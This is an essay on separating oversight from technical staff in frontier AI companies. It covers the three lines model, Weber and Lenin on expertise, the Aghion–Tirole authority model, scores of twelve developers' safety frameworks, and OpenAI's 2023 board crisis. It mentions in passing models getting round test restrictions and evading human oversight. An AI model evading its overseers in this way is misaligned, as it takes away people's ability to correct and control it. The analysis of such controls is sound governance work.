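# Separating Oversight and Control from Technical Staff in Frontier AI Companies

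## What it means to separate control from technical direction

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, and Google DeepMind does the same work within a much larger technology group. A company builds a model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process very large amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model to improve its answers. After further training and testing, the company decides whether to use the model internally, sell access to it or hold it back.

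The technical leadership of a frontier AI company consists of the researchers and executives who decide which models to train, how to train them, and when to use or release them. They are usually the research leads who run single projects, the managers above them, a chief scientist or chief technology officer, and the chief executive. They choose the data and training methods, divide computing power between projects, and judge when a model is ready.

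A control function is a person, team or committee whose job is to check, record or stop the work of others rather than to do that work. Frontier AI companies can have several. Before a training run or a release, risk reviewers judge what harm a model could do and whether the safeguards are good enough. Record-keepers list models and training runs, note how much computing power each run received, and log incidents, such as a model getting round a restriction during a test. Internal auditors are employees who test whether the company's controls work and who report to the board as well as to management. The board of directors oversees all of this and, in most companies, appoints the chief executive.

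Separating control from technical direction means giving oversight and control to people who neither make the technical decisions nor depend on those who do. The argument for doing so is that technical staff have a conflict of interest. A research lead who has spent a year on a model has a stake in its release, and may find it easy to read a doubtful test result as harmless. The difficulty is that people with no stake in a model often know little about it, and a reviewer who cannot follow the research has to take the researchers' word. Separation therefore comes in degrees, from a safety team inside the research division, which may understand the work well but have little independence from it, to outside directors, who may be independent but not understand the work.

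### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide this work according to the three lines model, formerly called the three lines of defence. The first line does the company's work and is responsible for the risks that come with it; in an AI company it would include the researchers and product teams. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports directly to the board. The first two lines are both part of management, so a head of risk normally answers to the same chief executive as the people whose risks she questions.

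The three lines of defense model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He points out that its popularity is weak evidence that it does, since companies may just be doing what others already do.

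Critics cited by Schuett complain that second-line staff work too closely with the profit-seekers and come to share their attitude to risk. They also complain that these staff lack the skill to challenge the first line's work. Moving risk staff closer to that work would help with the lack of skill but make them less independent. A further criticism is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and may not realise this.

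### Lenin and Weber on control and expertise

Long before AI companies existed, political theorists asked whether outsiders could control the work of specialists. Lenin was confident that they could. In *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917 shortly before his party took power in Russia, he argued that once the workers had overthrown the capitalists, they could take over the control of production and distribution "overnight". He claimed that capitalism had already reduced accounting and control to supervising, recording, simple arithmetic and writing receipts, operations "which any literate person can perform". In his view, mass literacy and the discipline that millions of workers had learned in the railways, the postal service and large factories had prepared people for the task.

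Lenin warned against confusing control and accounting with the question of the scientifically trained staff, the engineers and agronomists. He wrote that these specialists obeyed the capitalists today and would work even better tomorrow in obedience to the armed workers. His argument depends on two premises. One is that a checker needs the records but not the science behind them. The other is that specialists serve whoever holds authority over them, so a new master does not need to learn engineering.

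The task looked harder once Lenin was in government. In 1918 he counted "the strictest and universal accounting and control" as part of what he called the principal difficulty of the revolution. He was describing the scale of the work and did not withdraw the claim that ordinary people could do it, but the remark is evidence against the idea that they could take it over "overnight".

The German sociologist Max Weber was much less hopeful about the master's position. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises the bureaucracy in Weber's posthumous *Economy and Society* (1921/22) as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of officials with specific competence. Weber applied this description to private firms as well as states. In the chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in part in *The Anthropology of the State*, he wrote that the political master always stands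 before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". He included every kind of master, whether a parliament, an elected president, an absolute monarch, or even a people with referendums and the right to remove officials. Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Weber argued that officials had power because they knew things their master did not, and that they added to this advantage through secrecy. Being indispensable did not itself give them power, he remarked, just as slaves gained none from the dependence of slave economies on them. Officials resisted every attempt by a parliament to gain expert knowledge through its own investigations, because a badly informed parliament is powerless. Weber thought the problem was worse when the outsider faced a private company. In his view, business people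 know their own field better than officials do because their mistakes cost them money, and secrets are safer in a firm's books than in a government's files.

Weber and Lenin both thought that trained staff would serve almost anyone. In Weber's example, an occupying army can replace only the top officials and the administration will carry on. They disagreed about whether the new master would then know what the staff were doing. The main question is therefore whether checking a piece of work takes the same knowledge as doing it.

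How far a frontier AI company can separate control from technical direction depends on what is being checked. Someone with no training in machine learning can compare a list of training runs with the usage data from the company's chips and notice that a run is missing, but could not easily tell whether the researchers' tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if a model had one. Even the simple comparison requires some technical judgement. If researchers resume training an old model, somebody has to decide whether that is a new run, and the researchers may be the only people who understand the question.

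Weber also described how rulers defended themselves by gathering specialists into standing councils and using one expert to check another. These councils were cumbersome, and rulers gave them up once they valued quick, unified decisions above thorough preparation. A monarch could also replace an inconvenient official, because other candidates were always waiting for promotion, and only officials with private means could comfortably risk their posts. The power of dismissal can also weaken control. If technical leaders can replace the person who checks them, that person, like Weber's officials without private means, cannot comfortably risk the job by opposing them.

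### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a mathematical model on Weber's observation. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

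In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. One of their examples is a board and its management. In a frontier AI company, the overseer would be the principal and the technical staff would be the agent.

1. The staff look for a project on the overseer's behalf. There are several candidates, and at the outset they all look alike. Each would bring the overseer some gain and the staff some private benefit, such as experience, reputation or an easier job. For each side at least one candidate is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.
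2. Both sides investigate. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the staff learn it with probability e. A higher probability takes more effort, and certainty is out of reach.
3. If the overseer knows the values, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the staff recommend.
4. If she does not know and the staff do, they recommend the project that they like best. She approves it, because on average it brings her something and she has no better way to choose. The staff then have real authority without formal authority.
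5. If neither side knows, no project goes ahead.

The staff therefore decide in effect in (1 − E)e of cases. If E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, figures chosen only for illustration, the overseer decides in 20% of cases and the staff in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, even though she has the right to overrule them every time. If she investigates more closely, so that E rises to 0.5, and the staff still know as much as before, their share falls to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

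The more the overseer and the staff want the same thing, the less she loses when the staff choose. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement with α, the share of her best possible gain, B, that she can expect from the staff's favourite project. α lies between 0 and 1. If E is the probability that she learns what each project would yield, and e is the probability that the staff do, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her own effort. When α is close to 1, she loses little by approving a project she does not understand.

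Closer checking takes more of the overseer's time, and it also discourages the staff from investigating. They benefit from what they learn only when the overseer is uninformed, because an informed overseer makes the choice without them. If b is the private benefit the staff get from their favourite project, a little more effort is worth (1 − E)b to them. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts that from 0.8b to 0.5b. The 45% figure leaves out the resulting drop in effort.

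To see how large the effect could be, suppose for simplicity that the staff's cost of effort rises with the square of e. Their probability of finding out then falls from 0.9 to about 0.56, and the shares change again.

| Illustrative case | Overseer decides | Staff decide in effect | No project |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| E = 0.5, e = 0.9 (staff effort unchanged) | 50% | 45% | 5% |
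| E = 0.5, e = 0.56 (staff react) | 50% | 28% | 22% |

With B at 100 and the cost of the overseer's effort ignored, closer checking lowers her expected payoff from about 85 to 75 if α is 0.9, because it discourages people who would mostly have chosen well. If α is 0.5, it raises her payoff from 56 to 64. In this example, close checking helps her when the two sides want different things, which is also when a company most needs a control function. The lost effort still matters then, because technical staff are often the first to notice that a model does something dangerous, and a rule that makes them less curious makes such behavior more likely to be missed.

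Aghion and Tirole limit this drawback to work in which nobody knows the right action beforehand. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes people behave better. Both cases arise in a frontier AI company. A rule that every training run above a certain size must be logged makes clear what counts as a breach, so strict checks on it should not discourage research. Reviewing the choice between untried training methods is closer to the first case, because nobody knows the right choice beforehand.

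The overseer approves what she does not understand on the assumption that the staff's favourite project will never seriously harm her. That assumption suits ordinary business better than dangerous technology. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the candidate projects would cause her a loss. Even an overseer who knows nothing can then refuse approval until the staff give her information that rules out the harmful project. A safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a model or training run is safe enough to proceed, can put the same burden on the people who want to go ahead. This works only if the overseer can verify what they tell her, since otherwise she is still relying on their recommendation.

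Several ordinary pressures shift real authority towards the staff while the overseer keeps formal authority. An overseer responsible for too many matters learns less about each. Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a project would lose its value, the less she investigates it, until she approves it without looking. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who take no interest in the annual report until the documents arrive, when they usually have no choice but to accept it. Competition between AI developers could put a safety reviewer in the same position whenever a launch date is close.

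An overseer also cannot count on the staff to volunteer what they know. In an extension of the model, the staff have early information that would make her investigation easier. If she becomes informed and chooses for herself, they can expect a share β of their best private benefit. They pass the information on only if β is greater than e, the probability that they will learn enough to get their own choice approved. With e at 0.9, as in the example, they would share it only if the overseer's favourite project gave them more than 90% of what their own favourite would. Staff whose interests differ much from hers therefore do better by keeping quiet.

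### Five questions about a control function

These arguments give five questions to ask of any control function.

1. Who appoints and removes the checker? People whose next post depends on the technical leadership have a reason not to oppose it.
2. Who funds the function? The budget determines how many people it can hire and whether it has the computing power to run tests of its own. In the terms of the model, money buys a higher E.
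3. What can it see without permission? A reviewer who must ask for each document learns what the researchers are willing to show, as Weber's parliament did.
4. Can it stop work? A right to withhold approval beforehand is stronger than a right to halt work already under way. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which staff start without approval and the overseer can reverse them at a cost. She then steps in only when the expected harm is larger than that cost, and half of a very expensive training run is a lot to throw away.
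5. Who keeps the records on which it relies? Lenin's literate citizen can check the books only if the books are true.

An oversight function can do well on one of these and badly on another. Imagine a company whose board appoints the head of risk review and sets her budget, and whose chief executive cannot dismiss her. No training run may use more than 100 units of computing power without her approval, and she may read any document in the company. But the research division keeps the inventory of training runs, and researchers enter the figures themselves. A team that needs 120 units for one model splits the work into three stages of 40 and lists them as separate experiments. The head of risk review is as independent as the board intended, but nobody asks for her approval and she finds nothing above the limit in the inventory, so the run goes ahead without review.

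Suppose instead that the company takes record-keeping away from the researchers and has an engineer compile the inventory from the chips' usage data, which nobody in the research division can edit. He sees on the first day that the three stages belong to one run. But he reports to the head of research, who wants the model finished and decides on his promotion, so he has good reason not to mention his accurate records to the risk review office. The company could fix this by letting the office read the usage data directly or by moving the engineer into that office.

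## Who oversees whom in the published frameworks of twelve developers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Companies also use it to describe who tests a model, who approves its release and what the board hears about it. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

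METR counted some provision for accountability in all twelve policies, but its generous definition required a company only to state an intention to set up internal and external oversight. The count therefore does not show how much each company has promised or to whom the overseers would answer.

### The scoring method

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk. They took the criteria from a proposal that several of them helped write, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Three cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and the fourth covers governance, including who makes decisions and who checks them.

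A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Increasingly thorough commitments score 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher gave the first governance scores, and two others then compared all the scores across companies. The team read only the frameworks. It excluded research papers and model cards (the documents that developers publish about individual models) so that companies that publish a lot would not have an advantage.

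The totals are a poor guide to whether control is separate from technical direction, and the individual criteria are more useful, because the relevant criteria carry little weight in the totals. Internal audit, for example, makes up a tenth of the governance score and a fortieth of the overall score. A company that went from having no internal audit to having one that scored 90% would gain nine points for governance but only about two overall.

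### What the companies commit to

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. The table also gives percentage scores for six governance criteria that bear directly on separation.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | People who challenge management | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
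|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| G42 | 38 | 25 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 90 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 21 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Naver | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
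| Google DeepMind | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Magic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The companies did much better on a criterion not shown in the table, which requires a defined procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Most developers describe how they make the decision but say little about independent checks on it. Stelling and colleagues found that executives usually make the final decision.

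The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25%, but the researchers could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line, which makes the decisions, or the second, which challenges them. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, received 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. This arrangement is close to the opposite of separating oversight from technical staff, since a chief scientist normally belongs to the technical leadership.

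G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, has the clearest separation on paper. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom holds a research or product post. Its framework also provides for yearly external audits of compliance. SaferAI helped write the framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so G42's good result on SaferAI's criteria is less surprising.

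Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under corporate procedures that include independent internal audit. The researchers could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks of AI models and the safeguards against them, or only whether staff had followed procedure. External audit was more common, but often had the same limit. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to checking whether procedure was followed. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all twelve scored 0% on that point.

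Only OpenAI, which has a Safety and Security Committee, and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, but the company scored only 10% for having a system that reports risks to senior management and the board. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Naver's directors have formal authority, but the framework describes few ways for them to learn enough to use it.

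A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while one that did the same for risk analysis would score 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because AI companies can adopt the risk committees and auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. They also consider whether some of the best scores reflect the position of companies with less capable models, which can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

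### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

The version of Google DeepMind's framework that received 12% for governance was 3.0, from September 2025. The company replaced it with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. For a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, at which it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out roughly this procedure:

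1. Before the first release of a new frontier model outside the company, staff test how close it comes to the critical levels. They involve internal and external experts "as needed".
2. Staff develop safeguards, test them, and write an assessment of the risk that remains. They add a safety case for the most serious capabilities.
3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The release can go ahead only if it is.
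4. If staff later change the safety case in an important way, they submit it to the same function again.

Google DeepMind does not name this function or give its members. Version 2.0 of its framework listed three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but the company removed the names in version 3.0 and did not restore them in version 3.1. It did add a three-sentence section on governance, in which it says it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, reviews by legal, compliance and safety staff, and procedures for escalating problems. This would probably not raise the score much.

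Google DeepMind's framework requires the approver's consent for external releases once a model reaches one of the thresholds. Some internal uses also need approval, such as automating AI research, if the model has crossed a threshold for speeding up such research or for evading human oversight. But the framework does not require consent to continue training. The approver also has wide discretion to approve. It may consider what other public models can do, on the grounds that a release adds little risk if a rival's model has the same ability and weaker safeguards.

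Google (2026) partly fills this gap in its 2026 report on responsible AI, which states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. This forum may well be the "appropriate governance function", though Google does not say so in the framework. Its name places it in the division that builds the models. If research leaders hold the deciding votes, they are approving their own work. The forum could be fairly independent if the votes belong to safety and legal staff whose careers do not depend on those leaders.

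The board appears less directly involved. Google also has a council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, which advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. This advice could inform directors, but it is not approval of a model. Under the framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", again unnamed, review each new version of the framework and a yearly assessment of whether the company has followed its own rules.

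A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed its earlier thresholds and tighter security but called the governance section thin because outsiders could not learn from it who can block a release or how disputes between teams would be resolved.

These details matter most when the test results are unclear. In October 2026 Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new frontier model. The commentator thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in the summary of its safety assessment, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. The decision then depends less on measurement than on somebody's judgement of the remaining risk, and a person who wants the release may judge that risk differently from one who does not.

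### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Stelling and colleagues describe these four companies' arrangements as they appeared in the frameworks scored before February 2026. The companies may have reassigned roles since then.

Microsoft's framework gives designated senior executives authority over risk, and the company scored 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk, the highest score on that criterion. It also has a chief responsible AI officer, whose duties the researchers found unclear. Microsoft commits to retesting models at least every six months and lets employees report concerns anonymously, but it scored 0% for having people who can challenge management's decisions. Executives who own a risk belong to the first line. Naming them makes it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, but it does not provide anyone to check their decisions.

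Meta refers to a leadership team that takes part in risk decisions and brings in outside experts "where relevant". It promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Someone must therefore judge whether attackers could carry out the scenario without the model, and the strength of the promise depends on that person's independence.

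Amazon's framework is the most specific about who receives worrying test results. The team that tests models must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president runs the work under review but cannot keep the result to himself, because the other two receive the same report. But the development team then applies the safeguards, and the framework mentions no board committee on risk.

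xAI says in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if its risks are "material and unjustifiable". It also promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The framework scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. xAI weakened the document between February and August 2025. In the earlier version, it promised that external red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test the safeguards. In the later version, it says only that it may give such teams unredacted copies of its publications.

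The next table compares these arrangements on the five questions and adds a row for the board. The entries for Google DeepMind come from version 3.1 of its framework, and "not stated" means that the framework does not answer the question. The entries for the other four companies come from Stelling and colleagues and, on halting work, METR. "Not reported" means that neither source answers the question, although the company's own framework might.

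| Question | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks, and who appoints and removes them? | Unnamed "governance function"; appointment not stated | Senior executives with delegated authority; appointment not reported | A leadership team; appointment not reported | An evaluation team; appointment not reported | Not reported |
| Who funds the function? | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
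| What can it see without permission? | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The company may give outsiders unredacted documents |
| Can it stop work? | Can refuse external releases and some internal uses | Company sets conditions for halting release and development | Company sets conditions for halting release and development | Company sets conditions for halting release | Company may temporarily shut down a system |
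| Who keeps the records? | Not stated; the company reviews its own compliance yearly | Not reported; internal audit has an unclear scope | Not reported | Evaluation team reports results above the threshold | Not reported; the company reviews its own compliance |
| What reaches the board? | Unnamed bodies review new versions and the yearly assessment | Very little on a board committee | No board committee mentioned | No board committee mentioned | No board committee mentioned |

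Four of the five companies treat stopping work as a decision for the company as a whole and do not assign it to a particular person or body. A promise that "the company will stop" does not create a control function if the person who gives the order is also the person who wants to continue. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to a particular body but does not say who sits on it.

The two rows on appointment and funding are almost empty, partly because of what the researchers set out to measure. The criterion for a risk officer includes "sufficient resources", but no governance criterion is about appointing or dismissing a checker. A company could therefore score well for a risk committee even if the head of research appoints and can dismiss all its members.

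### How far published documents can be trusted as evidence

A company may have controls that its framework omits. Google's framework scored 10% for describing its governance structure, but a different Google document names the forum that approves releases. Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They still defend low marks for omissions, because they chose practices that they think companies ought to make public. This standard is reasonable for judging how accountable a company is to outsiders, but a score of 0% is much weaker evidence that a company has no risk officer or auditor.

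Companies may also leave details out of their frameworks on legal advice. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company has a reason to promise less than it does in practice.

The scores can also overstate a company's oversight, because they measure whether the company describes a process, not whether the process works. A company can get the same credit for an auditor with no expertise in AI as for a competent one. Companies may also fail to do what they have described. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. A risk committee could fail in the same way, for example by meeting only after a launch, and this would not affect the company's score.

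The scores also depend on what the researchers chose to read and reward. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and other safety practices, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to wording, since Meta makes more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind more often writes "may". They published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see how they reached it.

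The frameworks change quickly. In February 2026, after the researchers had finished their assessment, Anthropic replaced the version that had earned the top score. It explained its reasons at length, but companies do not always do so. Without an explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether vaguer wording reflects a weaker safeguard or only a more cautious writer. A control function is also less independent if technical leaders can rewrite the policy that creates it, because they can then remove the function when they object to it.

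Even an accurate and stable framework describes only what should happen when people follow it. It cannot show whether a risk officer would refuse a launch that the chief executive wanted, or whether the directors would support her if she did. That evidence has to come from cases where the risk officer and the chief executive disagreed.

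## OpenAI's board and its chief executive since 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The board had a strong legal position. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that built and sold the models. Its directors owed their duties to the mission, not to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, then the main investor, had a right to approve some transactions (Lopatto and Field 2026, reporting later court testimony), but it had no seat on the board.

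The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Sutskever and the outside directors formed the majority that removed Altman.

### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence about Altman's firing comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. In May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman. Several people involved in the firing testified under oath, but some had interests of their own. Sutskever, for example, still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was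 probably paying his lawyers.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner was used to the board not being well informed and concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

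In 2023 the outside directors learned more because members of the technical leadership came to them. Toner testified that an approach from Sutskever was one starting point for the dismissal, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that the outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, October 2025). He said most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati complained in her testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

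Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

Sutskever had checked little of what Murati told him. One passage accused Altman of lying to her about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about putting GPT-4 Turbo through the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever, who was chief scientist as well as a director, had not asked Kwon, and two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The three outside directors were in a worse position than he was to judge the accusation.

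### Five days in November

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Lopatto (2026) reports that Altman testified that the directors told him the same and refused to discuss the reasons. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned the same day.

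Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Those talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

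On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Murati and Sutskever signed. Late the next day OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined it.

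Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not a full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman answer the complaints. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

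### Why the dismissal failed

Altman later said on a podcast that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that lawyers raised the remark at the trial.

One explanation is that a board has no usable power over a chief executive whom the staff support. The directors could remove Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Much of OpenAI's value lay in what its researchers knew, and Microsoft's offer let them continue similar work under the same leader. Many of them also held shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. The officials in Weber's example of an occupied country kept working under new leaders, but OpenAI's staff were unwilling to do so because another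 employer was ready to take them.

The other explanation is that these directors prepared badly and explained too little. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several people, but he did not know whether they had. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Employees then had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a one-sentence accusation from directors most of them hardly knew. More of the staff might have accepted the decision if the directors had checked their evidence, published some of it and found a successor who would defend the decision.

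The testimony and WilmerHale's findings leave little doubt that the directors prepared poorly, but it is harder to say whether better preparation would have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the complaints better than anyone, and both still signed the letter. More information might therefore not have changed the outcome once the staff believed that the company was about to collapse. Preparing well would also have made secrecy difficult, because the directors could not have interviewed a dozen employees about Altman without a serious risk that he would hear of it.

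Under both explanations, the board was weak because its outside directors depended on two members of the technical leadership for their evidence, most of which came from one of them. The directors had little independent means of checking that evidence before dismissing Altman. When both informants then supported his return, the directors had few allies left inside the company. This failed dismissal shows that a board's right to dismiss is weak when the staff can leave together for a rich partner, though one case does not prove that a board always loses against its staff.

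### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee safety decisions at the company he ran. He left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency.

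The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the change because they supervise charities. Both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

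The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these commitments about safety oversight:

- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would prevent it.
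- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The third commitment is unusually strong because the SSC can refuse a release if it does not trust the test results. A reviewer who can act only when a model crosses a threshold depends on the people who run and interpret the tests.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates that opposed the restructuring, quotes this from the trial transcript and adds that he reported no pushback. His testimony is better evidence than a published policy because the SSC used its power and the company complied. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter did not say which models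 were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. Management may accept a delay of a few days for more data but refuse to cancel an important product.

Staff who would not accept the loss of their chief executive in 2023 have apparently accepted the delays, which came from some members of the same board. The SSC follows a known procedure and asks for much less than the removal of a chief executive, so employees have little reason to resign over its decisions.

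### The overlap between the two boards

OpenAI now has two boards. The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's board, which oversees the chief executive. In 2025 the two boards had almost the same members, and Altman sat on both. Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board.

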